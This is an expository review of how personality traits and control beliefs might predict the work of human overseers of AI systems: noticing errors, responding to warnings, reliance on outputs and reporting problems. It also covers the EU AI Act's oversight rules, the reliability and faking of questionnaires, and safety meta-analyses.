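# Personality and control beliefs in human overseers of AI: attention to warnings, deference to outputs and responsibility for safety

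## What an overseer of AI has to do, and which personal differences may matter

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person called the overseer monitors an AI system, judges its outputs and intervenes when needed. Organisations rely on overseers as a safeguard where a wrong output could do serious harm, and the European Union's AI Act requires oversight for uses it classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among these uses. Overseers differ in how closely they watch, how they respond to warnings, how readily they accept outputs and how responsible they feel for safety. Some of these differences may come from personality and beliefs about control, and employers hiring overseers may want to know which.

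*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hiring manager at a company where applicants record video answers to interview questions. One part of the AI system transcribes the answers. Another part, which the developers trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100 percent. The manager has many applicants to consider and little time for each. They read the scores, decide whom to invite to an in-person interview, and may ignore any score. They also have a warning tool that tracks transcription errors and sound quality. Poor audio garbles transcripts, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and a garbled transcript can lower a suitable applicant's score.

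### The four demands of the post

The warning tool covers only sound and transcription, so many problems with the scores trigger no alert. For example, the system might mark applicants down for a career path that was rare among the 1,000 earlier applicants. The manager can find such a failure only by checking recordings against scores unprompted. Gaube and colleagues note in their review of the obstacles to oversight that people do this badly over long uneventful stretches. The typical result is an error of omission, in which the overseer fails to act on a problem because the automation did not point it out.

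To respond to a warning, the manager has to notice the alert, work out what it means for this applicant and act before the rejection letter goes out. A manager who has seen twenty false alarms may dismiss a real alert. Another may obey every alert without checking it and discard sound scores. The TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends that an automated welfare system alert a human operator when, for example, income records conflict with declared income. Such an alert protects the claimant only if the operator then looks into the case.

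An overseer must also decide whether to accept or reject an output. Following a system's output is called reliance. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Psychologists call it an error of commission when an overseer acts on a wrong output despite available evidence that contradicts it, as when the manager rejects an applicant on a low score although the recording plainly shows good answers. Errors of omission and commission both result from automation bias, the tendency to use an automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Expertise does not remove this bias. TechDispatch reports a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI-suggested categories. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists of every experience level. Under-reliance gets less attention,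 but a manager who overrides sound scores on a hunch can treat applicants just as unfairly.

Finally, an overseer has to take responsibility for safety. Suppose the manager suspects that the system gives lower scores to people with certain accents. The manager can quietly rescore the current applicant, or can also report the pattern to the technicians and compliance officers, who can stop the scoring. When overseers fail to report a problem, it is often because they assume somebody else will deal with it. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the duties in their hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers.

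Fear, like indifference, can keep operators from overriding a recommendation. TechDispatch observes that they may dread the consequences if it later proves correct. Sometimes the organisation causes this fear. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had the authority to override the result, but they had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser's personality would predict very little about overrides in an office where the manager had prohibited them.

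Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a term from a theory of perception that distinguishes between how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones and how much evidence the person wants before intervening. Suppose that 50 of an AI's 1,000 scores are wrong. A manager who overrides 80 percent of the wrong scores and 20 percent of the right ones catches 40 errors and discards 190 sound scores. On the theory's standard assumptions, a colleague who discriminates exactly as well but needs less evidence could catch 95 percent of the errors, but would also discard about 460 sound scores. A distrustful temperament might produce the colleague's pattern without making anyone a better judge, so counting errors caught or overrides is not enough to identify who oversees well.

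### Conditions for effective oversight, in theory and in EU law

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions an overseer needs to meet to reduce risk. Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. A manager lacks it if nobody processes their overrides. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which risks are imminent and which action would avert them. Self-control is the capacity to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can destroy this capacity, and a sufficiently dull job can wear it away. An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks. A hiring manager who has been told to invite only the apparent best applicants may not want to invite others to correct for unfair scores.

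On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Effectiveness is also seen as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context.

Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder effective oversight. Only one, conscientiousness, is a broad personality trait, though they mention propensity to trust automation as another individual factor worth discussing. They expect conscientious overseers to do better on epistemic access, self-control and intentions. They rightly do not link the trait to causal power, since even a diligent overseer cannot stop a system with a broken stop button. They support these links with argument rather than measurements, and acknowledge that linking such factors to the conditions will in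 some cases need considerable empirical research.

The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues breaks these conditions down into steps that an organisation can check. For monitoring to succeed, the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervention to succeed, a workable action has to exist and the overseer has to be able to take it. In the framework, that ability includes willingness, which covers tolerance for risk and perceived responsibility, so personal differences have an explicit place in the design of oversight. The framework also divides the work into layers. The hiring manager reviews single cases in real time, a technician watches performance across many applicants, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Some failures appear only in the aggregate, so even a very attentive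 manager would not find them by reviewing one applicant at a time.

The AI Act approaches the matter from the side of the organisations. *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, places duties on the design and supply of high-risk systems. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must deliver it in such a form that overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
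- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in law enforcement and border control. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to the article.

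*Article 26*, also on the European Commission's site, covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

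Neither article mentions personality. Sterz and colleagues found little in the Act that corresponds to their condition of fitting intentions, because the law regulates actions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's emphasis on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. The Act therefore does not require employers to test candidates' traits, and an employer who does so must still provide the training, authority and support that it requires.

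These duties do not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and so cover the company in the hiring example. For AI embedded in the regulated products that Annex I covers, they will apply from 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

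### The traits in question

Locus of control is a person's general belief about what decides outcomes. People with an internal locus think that outcomes depend on their own actions, while people with an external locus attribute them to luck, other people or circumstances. Safety locus of control is the narrower belief about whether safe behaviour prevents accidents and injuries. These beliefs might matter because a manager who believes that careful review prevents unfair rejections has more reason to replay a recording than one who thinks that errors will slip through whatever anyone does. But people who are confident in their own influence might also override the AI needlessly, so an internal locus may not help with all four demands.

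The Big Five are broad traits that psychologists use to describe personality. Openness is curiosity and interest in new ideas, extraversion is sociability and assertiveness, agreeableness is a tendency to be cooperative and considerate, and neuroticism is a tendency to worry and feel other negative emotions. Conscientiousness covers self-discipline, order and planning, and the definition that Sterz and colleagues use also includes adherence to social norms. Adherence to norms could help or hinder oversight, because it may keep a manager checking recordings on a slow afternoon but also make the same manager reluctant to go against a score that everyone else in the department treats as authoritative.

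Other traits relate more directly to the task. Propensity to trust is a stable tendency to trust automated systems before using a particular one. Complacency potential is a stable tendency to monitor automation less than its reliability warrants. Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, and it might matter most when checking a score means spending ten minutes reading a transcript. Researchers measure these traits mainly with questionnaires, and what the results mean depends partly on which scale they use.

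A trait is a tendency that a person shows across situations and over months or years. Exhaustion is a state, which can make a conscientious manager careless one day and pass within a few days. Judging an applicant's answers is a skill, which people acquire through training and practice and can lose through disuse. An employer can respond to exhaustion with shorter shifts and to a lack of skill with training, but it takes traits into account mainly when deciding whom to appoint and how to arrange the work around them. Automation bias is not clearly a trait, a state or a skill, because a system that works well for a long time can induce it in almost anyone.

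A candidate's age or other demographic group is a poor substitute for measuring the candidate's traits. Even where older and younger people, or men and women, differ on average in some tendency, individuals within each group usually differ far more than the group averages do.

### Reading a correlation

Studies usually report the link between a trait and a behaviour as a correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1. A positive value means that people who score higher on the trait tend to show more of the behaviour, and a negative value means that they tend to show less. At zero, the trait gives no help in a straight-line prediction. The square of r is the share of variation that trait and behaviour have in common, so an r of 0.2 corresponds to 4 percent. Another way to read the figure is to ask how often a person from the upper half on the trait also falls in the upper half on the behaviour. Chance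 alone would give 50 percent. If both follow a bell curve together, the values are these:

| r | Shared variation | Upper half on the trait who are also in the upper half on the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |

If conscientiousness correlated at 0.2 with the quality of review, a company that drew its managers at random from the more conscientious half of candidates would get a better-than-median reviewer 56% of the time, compared with 50% if it drew from all candidates. This would help somewhat over a hundred appointments but make little difference to any one of them.

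Small studies also leave r uncertain. With 100 participants, an observed 0.2 is compatible with true values from about zero to 0.38. Imprecise measurement lowers the observed correlation. If the trait scale has a reliability of 0.8 and the behavioural test one of 0.5, where 1 would mean no random error, a true correlation of 0.3 shows up as about 0.19. A correlation also does not establish a cause. For instance, conscientious people may end up in better-run departments, where everyone catches more errors.

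Studies may measure trust, which is an attitude, or reliance, which is a behaviour. The difference matters because a questionnaire on trust does not record what anyone did with a wrong score. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (Alarcon and Capiola, 2025) proposes a sequence in which individual differences and perceptions of a system shape attitudes towards it, and those attitudes lead to behaviour. The correlation between the two ends of such a sequence weakens with each added link. If propensity to trust correlated at 0.3 with trust in the scoring system, that trust correlated at 0.3 with reliance on it, and nothing else connected propensity to reliance, the two would correlate at only 0.09. A trait can therefore predict quite well how people feel about a system but be a poor predictor of whether they will catch its mistakes. To decide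 whether these traits are worth acting on, we need to know how well they predict the four behaviours themselves.

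## Choosing a measure of control beliefs and personality

In most questionnaires on these traits, people rate how much they agree with short statements. Questionnaires with similar names can measure different beliefs, so an employer who picks the wrong one may learn little about how a candidate would oversee an AI system.

Researchers usually measure a questionnaire's reliability with Cronbach's alpha. Alpha is high when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others, and it rises with the number of items. They generally want an alpha of at least 0.7. Because alpha comes from a single sitting, it does not show whether a person would get the same score next month.

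### Control over life, work and safety

Rotter's 1966 scale covers life in general, from exam grades to world affairs, because Rotter wanted to capture an expectation that people carry from one situation into the next. It has 29 pairs of statements, 23 of them scored, and respondents pick the statement in each pair that comes closer to their own view. Later adaptations have not always been reliable. *Existential Vacuum and External Locus of Control as Predictors of Burnout*, a study of nurses, used 22 yes-or-no items in Rotter's style, and alpha was only 0.63 for the external items and 0.68 for the internal ones.

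Rotter's scale put luck and other people at the same external end. In the 1970s Levenson separated them, with eight items each for internality, powerful others and chance. Someone who thinks powerful people run things can still try to persuade them, but persuasion is no use against chance. *Development of the Multidimensional Health Locus of Control (MHLC) Scales* (1978) applied the same division to health. The division could also matter for overseers, because a single internal–external score would not distinguish the two external beliefs. A hiring manager who thinks the AI's developer controls the errors might report a suspicious pattern, while one who thinks errors strike at random might not bother.

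The scale described in Spector's *Work Locus of Control Scale WLCS* measures beliefs about control over events at work. Alpha was 0.86 among 1,170 people in five English-speaking countries, but lower in Asia and in some other countries where English is not the main language. Scores correlate at about 0.50 to 0.55 with general locus of control, so the two share only 25 to 30 percent of their variance. *Development of the Work Locus of Control Scale* (1988) reports correlations with job satisfaction, intention to quit, perceived influence, role stress and views of supervisors. These outcomes mostly concern how people feel about their jobs, and none measures whether a person notices errors.

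Jones and Wuebker derived a safety scale from Rotter's in 1985 to predict employees' accidents and injuries, and later found that it correlated only moderately with general locus of control. Hunter (2002), in *Development of an aviation safety locus of control scale*, reworded the items for flying and gave them to about 480 pilots. He scored internality and externality separately, and the two correlated at -0.42. If they were perfect opposites, the correlation would be much closer to -1, so some pilots evidently believe both that care prevents accidents and that luck plays a part. By contrast, *Assessing Locus of Control in Pilots* found that among 476 European pilots, after allowing for measurement error, internality and externality correlated strongly enough to justify a single score. Pilots with more flight hours were also more internal, even after controlling for age. Experience may therefore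 change the belief, so a candidate's score may partly reflect their previous jobs.

Mazaheri, Hidarnia and Ghofranipour (2012), in *Safety education and control*, translated Hunter's 20 items into Persian for steelworkers and kept 12 of them after analysing 317 replies. The 12 items fell into three groups: workers' own conduct, equipment and rules, and chance. Some of the reported factor loadings, which show how closely an item goes with its group, are above 1. That should not happen in a standard analysis, so the division needs checking on new data. It is still sensible to separate equipment and rules from chance, because a worker who blames accidents on unsafe equipment may be right, and so may an overseer who blames bad scores on the training data. Neither is a fatalist, but both could count as external on a two-way scale.

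The newest safety scale comes from Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2025), in *Owning Workplace Safety*. They wrote 30 items, tested them on 329 nurses and nursing assistants, and refined them with another 311 nurses. Of the 14 remaining items, seven express the belief that safe behaviour prevents accidents, and seven express the belief that accidents are unavoidable or due to luck or fate. The statistical model fitted well only after the researchers allowed for the overlap within two pairs of similarly worded items.

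The scale was developed with nurses, but its items do not mention nursing, so other workplaces could use it unchanged. It has two gaps that matter for oversight. The researchers dropped the item "Only the organization can control occupational accidents and injuries", so a low score indicates fatalism but does not show whether someone thinks that management controls accidents. The items also refer to employees in general, so a person could agree that employees who behave safely have fewer accidents and still think that their own conduct makes little difference.

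### Measures aimed at technology

Beier's German questionnaire from the late 1990s on control beliefs in dealing with technology asks people, among other things, whether they can solve technical problems on their own. This is close to asking how competent they feel. A hiring manager who can solve technical problems may still doubt that checking recordings prevents unfair rejections.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the first scale of complacency potential in 1993. They started with 100 statements of attitudes towards automation, which four readers narrowed to 16. The items concern particular machines, including video recorders. In the original sample of 139 people, alpha for the scale's four parts ranged from 0.82 to 0.95. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, retested the scale on 475 online workers. Alpha was 0.71 for the confidence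 part but only 0.39, 0.38 and 0.34 for the parts on reliance, trust and safety. They could obtain only 12 of the 16 items, but the missing items alone are unlikely to explain so large a fall. Outdated technology in the items and the small original sample may also have contributed.

Their replacement has ten items, names no particular technology, and turned out to consist of two separate scales. Alleviating Workload covers willingness to hand work over to automation, and Monitoring covers attitudes to watching automation while busy with other things. The two correlate at only 0.14, so adding them together would make little sense. Monitoring suits an overseer's job better, and only Monitoring predicted how often respondents expected to check automation in imagined situations.

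Merritt published a six-item scale of propensity to trust in 2011. It correlates at 0.54 with the 1993 complacency scale but at only 0.16 with Monitoring. The 1993 scale therefore measures trust to a considerable extent, and the results of a study that used it may reflect trust more than inattention.

| Measure | Items | Sample item or its content | Alpha | High score means | Built to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
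| Rotter, 1966 | 23 scored pairs | Misfortune comes from bad luck, or from people's own mistakes | About 0.7 | External | Behaviour across many situations |
| Levenson, 1970s | 24 | Accidental happenings control my life | About 0.6 to 0.8 | More of the belief in question | The same, with chance and powerful others apart |
| Spector | 16 | "A job is what you make of it" | 0.86 | External | Attitudes and behaviour at work |
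| Jones and Wuebker's safety scale, in the version of Mazaheri and colleagues | 20, cut to 12 | "Avoiding accidents is a matter of luck" | 0.85, then 0.74 | Depends on the group of items | Accidents and injuries |
| Hunter | 20 | Similar statements about pilots and flying | "Acceptable" | Separate internal and external scores | Hazardous events in flying |
| Tedone and colleagues | 14 | "Accidents and injuries are just random events" | 0.77 | Internal | Safe behaviour and injuries |
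| Complacency potential, 1993 | 16 | "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller" | 0.82 to 0.95; later 0.34 to 0.71 | More favourable to automation | Poor monitoring of automation |
| Alleviating Workload, 2019 | 5 | "Automation should be used to ease people's workload" | 0.84 | Readier to hand work over | Poor monitoring of automation |
| Monitoring, 2019 | 5 | "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" | 0.77 | Less inclined to monitor | Poor monitoring of automation |
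| Propensity to trust, 2011 | 6 | "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" | 0.89 | More trusting | Trust in automated systems |

For the Big Five, the main choice is between long and short questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory-2 has 12 items for each trait, while the Ten-Item Personality Inventory has two. Two items can hardly cover both the orderly and the hard-working sides of conscientiousness, so the shorter questionnaire suits large surveys better than decisions about staff. The usual short form of the need for cognition scale has 18 items on matters such as whether a person prefers complex problems to simple ones.

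### Matching the measure to the post

A general item leaves respondents to imagine the situation. One may think of exams and another of road accidents, and the resulting differences in their scores have nothing to do with reviewing an AI's output. People's beliefs also vary from one area of life to another. Someone may feel in charge of their career but helpless in front of a computer, and a general score averages the two. Tedone and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Shaffer and Postlethwaite to support using context-specific measures for context-specific outcomes. Specific wording can also reveal differences that a vaguer item would hide. Merritt and colleagues wrote a heavy workload into many of their items because they suspected that nearly everyone would otherwise claim to monitor often.

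A close match has drawbacks too. Items about particular machines go out of date, as those from 1993 did. If the items closely resemble the outcome, a correlation between the two may mean little, because people are partly answering the same question twice. This happens when people who call monitoring a waste of time also predict that they will seldom monitor. Researchers can only find out whether the scale is useful by testing what people do.

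Holthausen's *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* takes matching further by measuring trust in a particular driving situation, on the grounds that different factors influence different types of trust. Such a scale suits research on a system already in use, but it is less suited to hiring because candidates have not yet worked with the system.

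None of the safety scales above covers harm to people whom an AI system misjudges. An employer could write new items, such as "Careful review prevents unfair rejections", which would fit the idea of an AI locus of control. But a reworded scale has to be tested as a new one. Tedone and colleagues needed two samples, 640 people in all, before they settled on their items, and few employers have that many overseers.

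Whichever scale an employer chooses, locus of control is easy to confuse with self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's own ability to do something, and motivation, which is willingness to do it. Tedone and colleagues distinguish both from the belief that safe behaviour affects what happens. A hiring manager may believe that careful review prevents unfair rejections but doubt their own ability to judge a garbled recording. Another may be confident in judging recordings but expect nobody to act on an override. A third may believe that review works and that they can do it well, but not want to spend the afternoon listening. Training in judging recordings would help only the first manager.

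Some scales mix two different beliefs. *Work‐System Factors Associated With Patient Safety Nursing Activities*, a Korean study, describes its seven-item Safety Control Scale both as nurses' perceived capacity to manage risks and as their belief that their actions influence outcomes. The scale's alpha of 0.89 shows that answers to the items are correlated, but not which of the two beliefs they measure.

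### Checking which end is high

High scores on Rotter's and Spector's scales indicate an external locus of control, while high scores on Tedone and colleagues' scale indicate an internal one. A correlation of 0.2 with a safe behaviour on a scale scored in one direction therefore corresponds to -0.2 on a scale scored in the other. An employer who borrows a cut-off without checking the direction of scoring could appoint the candidates they meant to avoid.

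Papers do not always make clear what a high score means. In describing their method, Tedone and colleagues first state that high scores reflect greater externality and, two sentences later, that they reflect greater internality. The note beneath their scale confirms that internality is correct. Respondents answer from 1 to 5, and the scorer subtracts each answer to a luck item from 6 before averaging all 14 items. Without this step, a candidate who fully endorses safe behaviour and fully rejects luck would average 3, the same as a complete fatalist or a person who ticks the middle box throughout.

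*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* has a similar contradiction. Its results section describes high scorers on Monitoring as less complacent, but its discussion describes them as less inclined to monitor. The items support the discussion, because agreeing that constant monitoring is a waste of time raises the score. The scale's name makes the mistake easy, since most readers would expect a high Monitoring score to mean that someone monitors well.

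### How precise one person's score is

Reliability also determines how far an employer can trust a single score. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a person's observed score and the score they would get without random error. It equals the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability. For the nurses' scale, with an alpha of 0.77, it is about 0.48 standard deviations. A 95 percent band extends about 0.94 standard deviations (1.96 × 0.48) on either side of the score.

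The nurses in *Owning Workplace Safety* averaged 3.90, with a standard deviation of 0.42. For a candidate who scores exactly 3.90, the band runs from about 3.5 to 4.3. If scores follow a bell curve, this covers roughly the 17th to the 83rd percentile, so the candidate might be fairly fatalistic or unusually confident that care prevents accidents. Comparing two candidates is harder because both scores contain error. Their scores would have to differ by about 0.56 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so an employer should not prefer a candidate with 4.1 to one with 3.7 on this basis. Even a split at the median would put about one person in six on the wrong side. These figures concern only how well the scale measures the belief, not whether the belief predicts good oversight.

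A longer scale would narrow the error band around a person's score, but reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about 38 items of the same quality, and the band would still extend about 0.6 standard deviations each way.

Random errors largely cancel out when scores are averaged across a group. With 100 overseers in each of two departments, an employer could detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between the averages. The scale can therefore show whether one department is more fatalistic than another, or whether a course has shifted the average belief. It is also suitable for research, because a reliability of 0.77 lowers a correlation by only about 12 percent. A surprising score for one person is at most a reason to ask further questions, and it should not decide an appointment.

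### Faking when a job is at stake

Random error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but applicants have a reason to raise theirs. Anyone applying for a safety post can guess which answer the employer wants to an item that calls accidents random. An applicant who gives the best answer to all 14 items scores 5, which is 2.6 standard deviations above the nurses' average. Modest exaggeration is harder to spot, and an average person who improved only four answers by one point each would still rise to about the 75th percentile.

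The nurses had no such reason to exaggerate, since they received a small payment or gift card whatever they answered. The same is true of the online workers who tested the complacency scales. Both research teams screened out careless respondents, for example with items that told people which answer to tick, but an applicant who is faking reads every item carefully and easily passes these checks. Averaging over many applicants does not remove the problem either, because they mostly exaggerate in the same direction.

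The best answer is less obvious for propensity to trust. Some applicants may guess a company that has just bought an AI system wants enthusiasts, while others may guess it wants sceptics. Their scores would then partly reflect these guesses.

Hunter suggested that pilots might use his scale to reflect on their own attitudes, or that researchers might use it to adjust for differences between pilots when studying other causes of accidents. In either case, people have little reason to fake their answers, provided those answers stay out of personnel files.

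## What these traits predict in hazardous work

Researchers have tested control beliefs and personality mostly in factories, mines, hospitals and transport, where mistakes cause injuries and employers keep some record of them. They measure how safely people work and how often they get hurt. Luck affects injuries much more than it affects behaviour, so a trait may predict who works safely but hardly predict who gets injured. Whether any of these results apply to people who oversee AI depends on how similar the work is.

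### Accident proneness and chance

In 1919 Greenwood and Woods published a study of accident records of women in British munitions factories. Most women had no accidents and a few had several. Differences in workers' liability to accidents accounted for this pattern better than pure chance did. Psychologists later called this liability accident proneness, and many took it for a lasting trait that employers could screen for.

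The statistical objection is that chance alone concentrates accidents on a few people. Suppose 50 accidents in a year fall at random on 100 equally careful workers. On average, about 61 workers have no accident, 30 have one and 9 have two or more. Those 9 workers have about 20 of the 50 accidents. Their risk is the same as everyone else's, though a safety manager who saw these records might want to dismiss them. If they stayed, they would have, on average, only four or five of the next year's 50 accidents.

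Real differences in workers' accident risk are hard to spot in accident records. Suppose that in a plant of 100 workers, half average one accident every four years and the other half average three in the same period. About 10 workers would have two or more accidents in a given year, compared with about 9 if all 100 averaged two every four years. To find out whether people really differ, researchers need to see whether the same workers have accidents again in a later period. They also need to compare workers who do the same job, because someone at a dangerous machine will have more accidents whatever their personality.

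Chance also limits how well any questionnaire can predict accidents. In the second plant, scores from a questionnaire that measured each worker's liability perfectly would correlate at only about 0.33 with the number of accidents in one year. Over four years the correlation would rise to about 0.58, because chance has less effect on totals over a longer period. A correlation of 0.2 with a year's accidents may therefore reflect a larger difference in risk than it suggests.

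### Control beliefs in hospitals, transport and mines

Jones and Wuebker intended their safety scale for screening job applicants. *Owning Workplace Safety* cites their first study, from 1985, and several later ones as evidence that workers with more external beliefs report more accidents. In a study of 283 hospital employees that Jones and Wuebker published in 1993, those with more external beliefs reported more accidents, and more severe and costly injuries. Each difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but with 283 people a correlation of about 0.12 is enough for significance, so the effects may have been small.

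Both researchers had commercial links to safety testing. In 1988 they wrote a technical report for London House, the test publisher that developed the Employee Safety Inventory, which includes a scale of safety locus of control. Jones had earlier co-written a technical report for an insurance company. *The Accident Risk Management Questionnaire (ARM-Q)*, by Fogarty and Shardlow, examined the Australian version of the inventory, which employers used about 5,000 times a year for hiring and training. The publisher gave Fogarty and Shardlow only the abstracts of 26 technical reports on the original test. Jones co-wrote one of these reports, which claimed a return of about 1,400 percent on the cost of testing, but Fogarty and Shardlow could not substantiate the figure. Outsiders cannot check unpublished reports, and a publisher has little reason to publicise a test's failures, though a commercial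 interest does not make the results wrong.

Fogarty and Shardlow then ran their own study of 680 employees at 14 road transport companies. The employees filled in the questionnaire at safety training sessions run by the consultancy that had adapted it for Australia. The companies later supplied records of accidents, compensation claims and sick leave. The researchers removed 36 people whose answers looked distorted or careless. Among the rest, five of the questionnaire's scales together explained about 16 percent of the variation in the number of accidents, which would correspond to a correlation of 0.4, a high figure for accidents.

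Chance probably explains most of this figure. When researchers fit five scales to data from a small group, the scales always explain some of the variation by chance, and the expected share is five divided by one less than the number of people. That is 23 percent for a company with 23 employees and 4 percent for one with 119. Fogarty and Shardlow did not adjust for this. Across the companies with accident figures, chance would produce about 12 or 13 percent. The remaining 3 or 4 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 for all five scales together, and only one of them measures safety locus of control. In the largest company, the scales explained 2 to 4 percent of the variation in claims and sick leave, which is no better than chance.

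Fogarty and Shardlow note that many companies kept poor records, so the true relationship is probably stronger than the one they found. Poor records do weaken correlations, but this does not offset the element of chance in their figure. Still, the questionnaire came before the accidents, which is better than asking workers about their beliefs after they have been injured.

Haas and Yorio (2019), in *The role of risk avoidance and locus of control*, surveyed 1,334 mineworkers at 20 mines about near misses, which are incidents that could have caused harm but did not. According to Safety+Health's *Risk-averse miners less prone to near misses*, the miners reported how often they had experienced near misses in the past six months, and the researchers checked this against company reports. Each extra point of internal control was associated with a 14 percent lower probability of a near miss, and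 each extra point of risk avoidance with a 34 percent lower probability. A miner's wish to avoid danger thus seems to matter more than a belief in control, unless the miners' scores varied much less on risk avoidance.

Near misses are an imperfect measure of safety because a miner has to notice one before reporting it. If internal miners pay closer attention, they may report incidents that others overlook, and the survey would underestimate how much safer they are. But miners who like to think of themselves as careful may forget or leave out their own near misses.

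*Owning Workplace Safety* cites several studies of control beliefs, including one of airline pilots by You, Ji and Han (2013) that examined safe operating behaviour rather than accidents. Experience complicates such studies because pilots with more flight hours tend to hold more internal control beliefs and have also had more practice at flying safely. Belief and safe flying could therefore be correlated even if the belief made no difference.

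### Traits and safety climate across many studies

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 90 published studies, so its estimates depend less on the peculiarities of any one sample. It excludes driving because many studies mix work trips with private ones, and because driving accidents seem to have partly different causes from other accidents at work. Its measure of safe behaviour covers compliance (following required procedures) and participation (voluntary efforts such as raising concerns or helping colleagues).

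They also examined safety climate, which is workers' shared perception of how much their organisation values safety in practice. Some studies relate each worker's view of the climate to that worker's behaviour or accidents. Others average the views of a work group or organisation and relate the average to the group's record.

The table gives the correlations Christian and colleagues found, followed in brackets by their estimates of what the correlations would be without random measurement error. Employers have to work with imperfect scores, so the unbracketed figures are the better guide to how well a questionnaire predicts in practice.

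| Predictor | Safe behaviour | Accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Internal locus of control | 0.28 (0.35) | -0.20 (-0.26) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.15 (0.18) | -0.22 (-0.26) |
| Neuroticism | Too few studies | 0.15 (0.19) |
| Extraversion | Too few studies | -0.06 (-0.07), not significant |
| Risk taking | -0.23 (-0.28) | 0.16 (0.20), not significant |
| Safety climate, each worker's own view | 0.39 (0.49) | -0.11 (-0.14) |
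| Safety climate, group average | 0.43 (0.51) | -0.34 (-0.39) |

At an observed correlation of 0.28, a worker in the half of the staff with more internal control beliefs would also be in the safer-behaving half about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Christian and colleagues estimate that the corrected correlation ranges from 0.11 to 0.60 across 80 percent of settings, so an employer cannot assume that the average applies to a particular workplace.

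Internal locus of control had a corrected correlation of 0.43 with participation but only 0.25 with compliance. This difference could be due to chance, because the margins of error overlap and the figures come from only three and four samples respectively. A real difference is plausible, because supervisors can make almost everyone follow a rule, whereas people are more likely to volunteer effort if they expect it to prevent harm.

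Oddly, conscientiousness correlates more strongly with accidents than with safe behaviour. If conscientious people have fewer accidents because they work more safely, the link with accidents should be the weaker one. This may be partly because Christian and colleagues counted studies of cognitive failures (everyday lapses such as forgetting or overlooking things) as studies of conscientiousness. Such lapses can cause accidents even among people who follow every rule. The difference may also be due to chance, since each figure for conscientiousness rests on only four or five samples.

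An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke and Robertson (2005), which included accidents outside work, also linked low conscientiousness to accidents, with a corrected correlation of 0.27. The correlation for low agreeableness was 0.26. Extraversion predicted traffic accidents but not accidents at work. Christian and colleagues found too few studies of agreeableness or openness to include either trait. They searched Clarke and Robertson's references for studies, so the two results for conscientiousness probably share some data.

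*The influence of individual differences on organizational safety attitudes* (Henning, 2008) surveyed 190 engineering and occupational safety students and found that agreeableness, conscientiousness and fatalism were related to all six safety attitudes measured. This is weak evidence about conduct at work, because the survey measured students' attitudes, not workers' behavior.

Safety climate is more closely related to safe behaviour than any of these traits is. In *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety*, Beus, Dhanani and McCord (2015) found that perceptions of safety climate accounted for most of the explained variation in safety-related behaviour, but agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism still contributed a share of their own.

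For accidents, how safety climate compares with locus of control depends on how researchers measure climate. A worker's own view of the climate correlates with that worker's accidents at only -0.11, compared with -0.20 for locus of control. The group figure for climate is larger, at -0.34, but it can't fairly be compared with an individual figure. Whether one worker gets hurt in a given year is largely luck, and some of that luck evens out across a department of 50. Christian and colleagues give no group figure for control beliefs, so we can't tell from their results whether a department of workers who feel they have little control over accidents would have more of them than a department with a poor safety climate.

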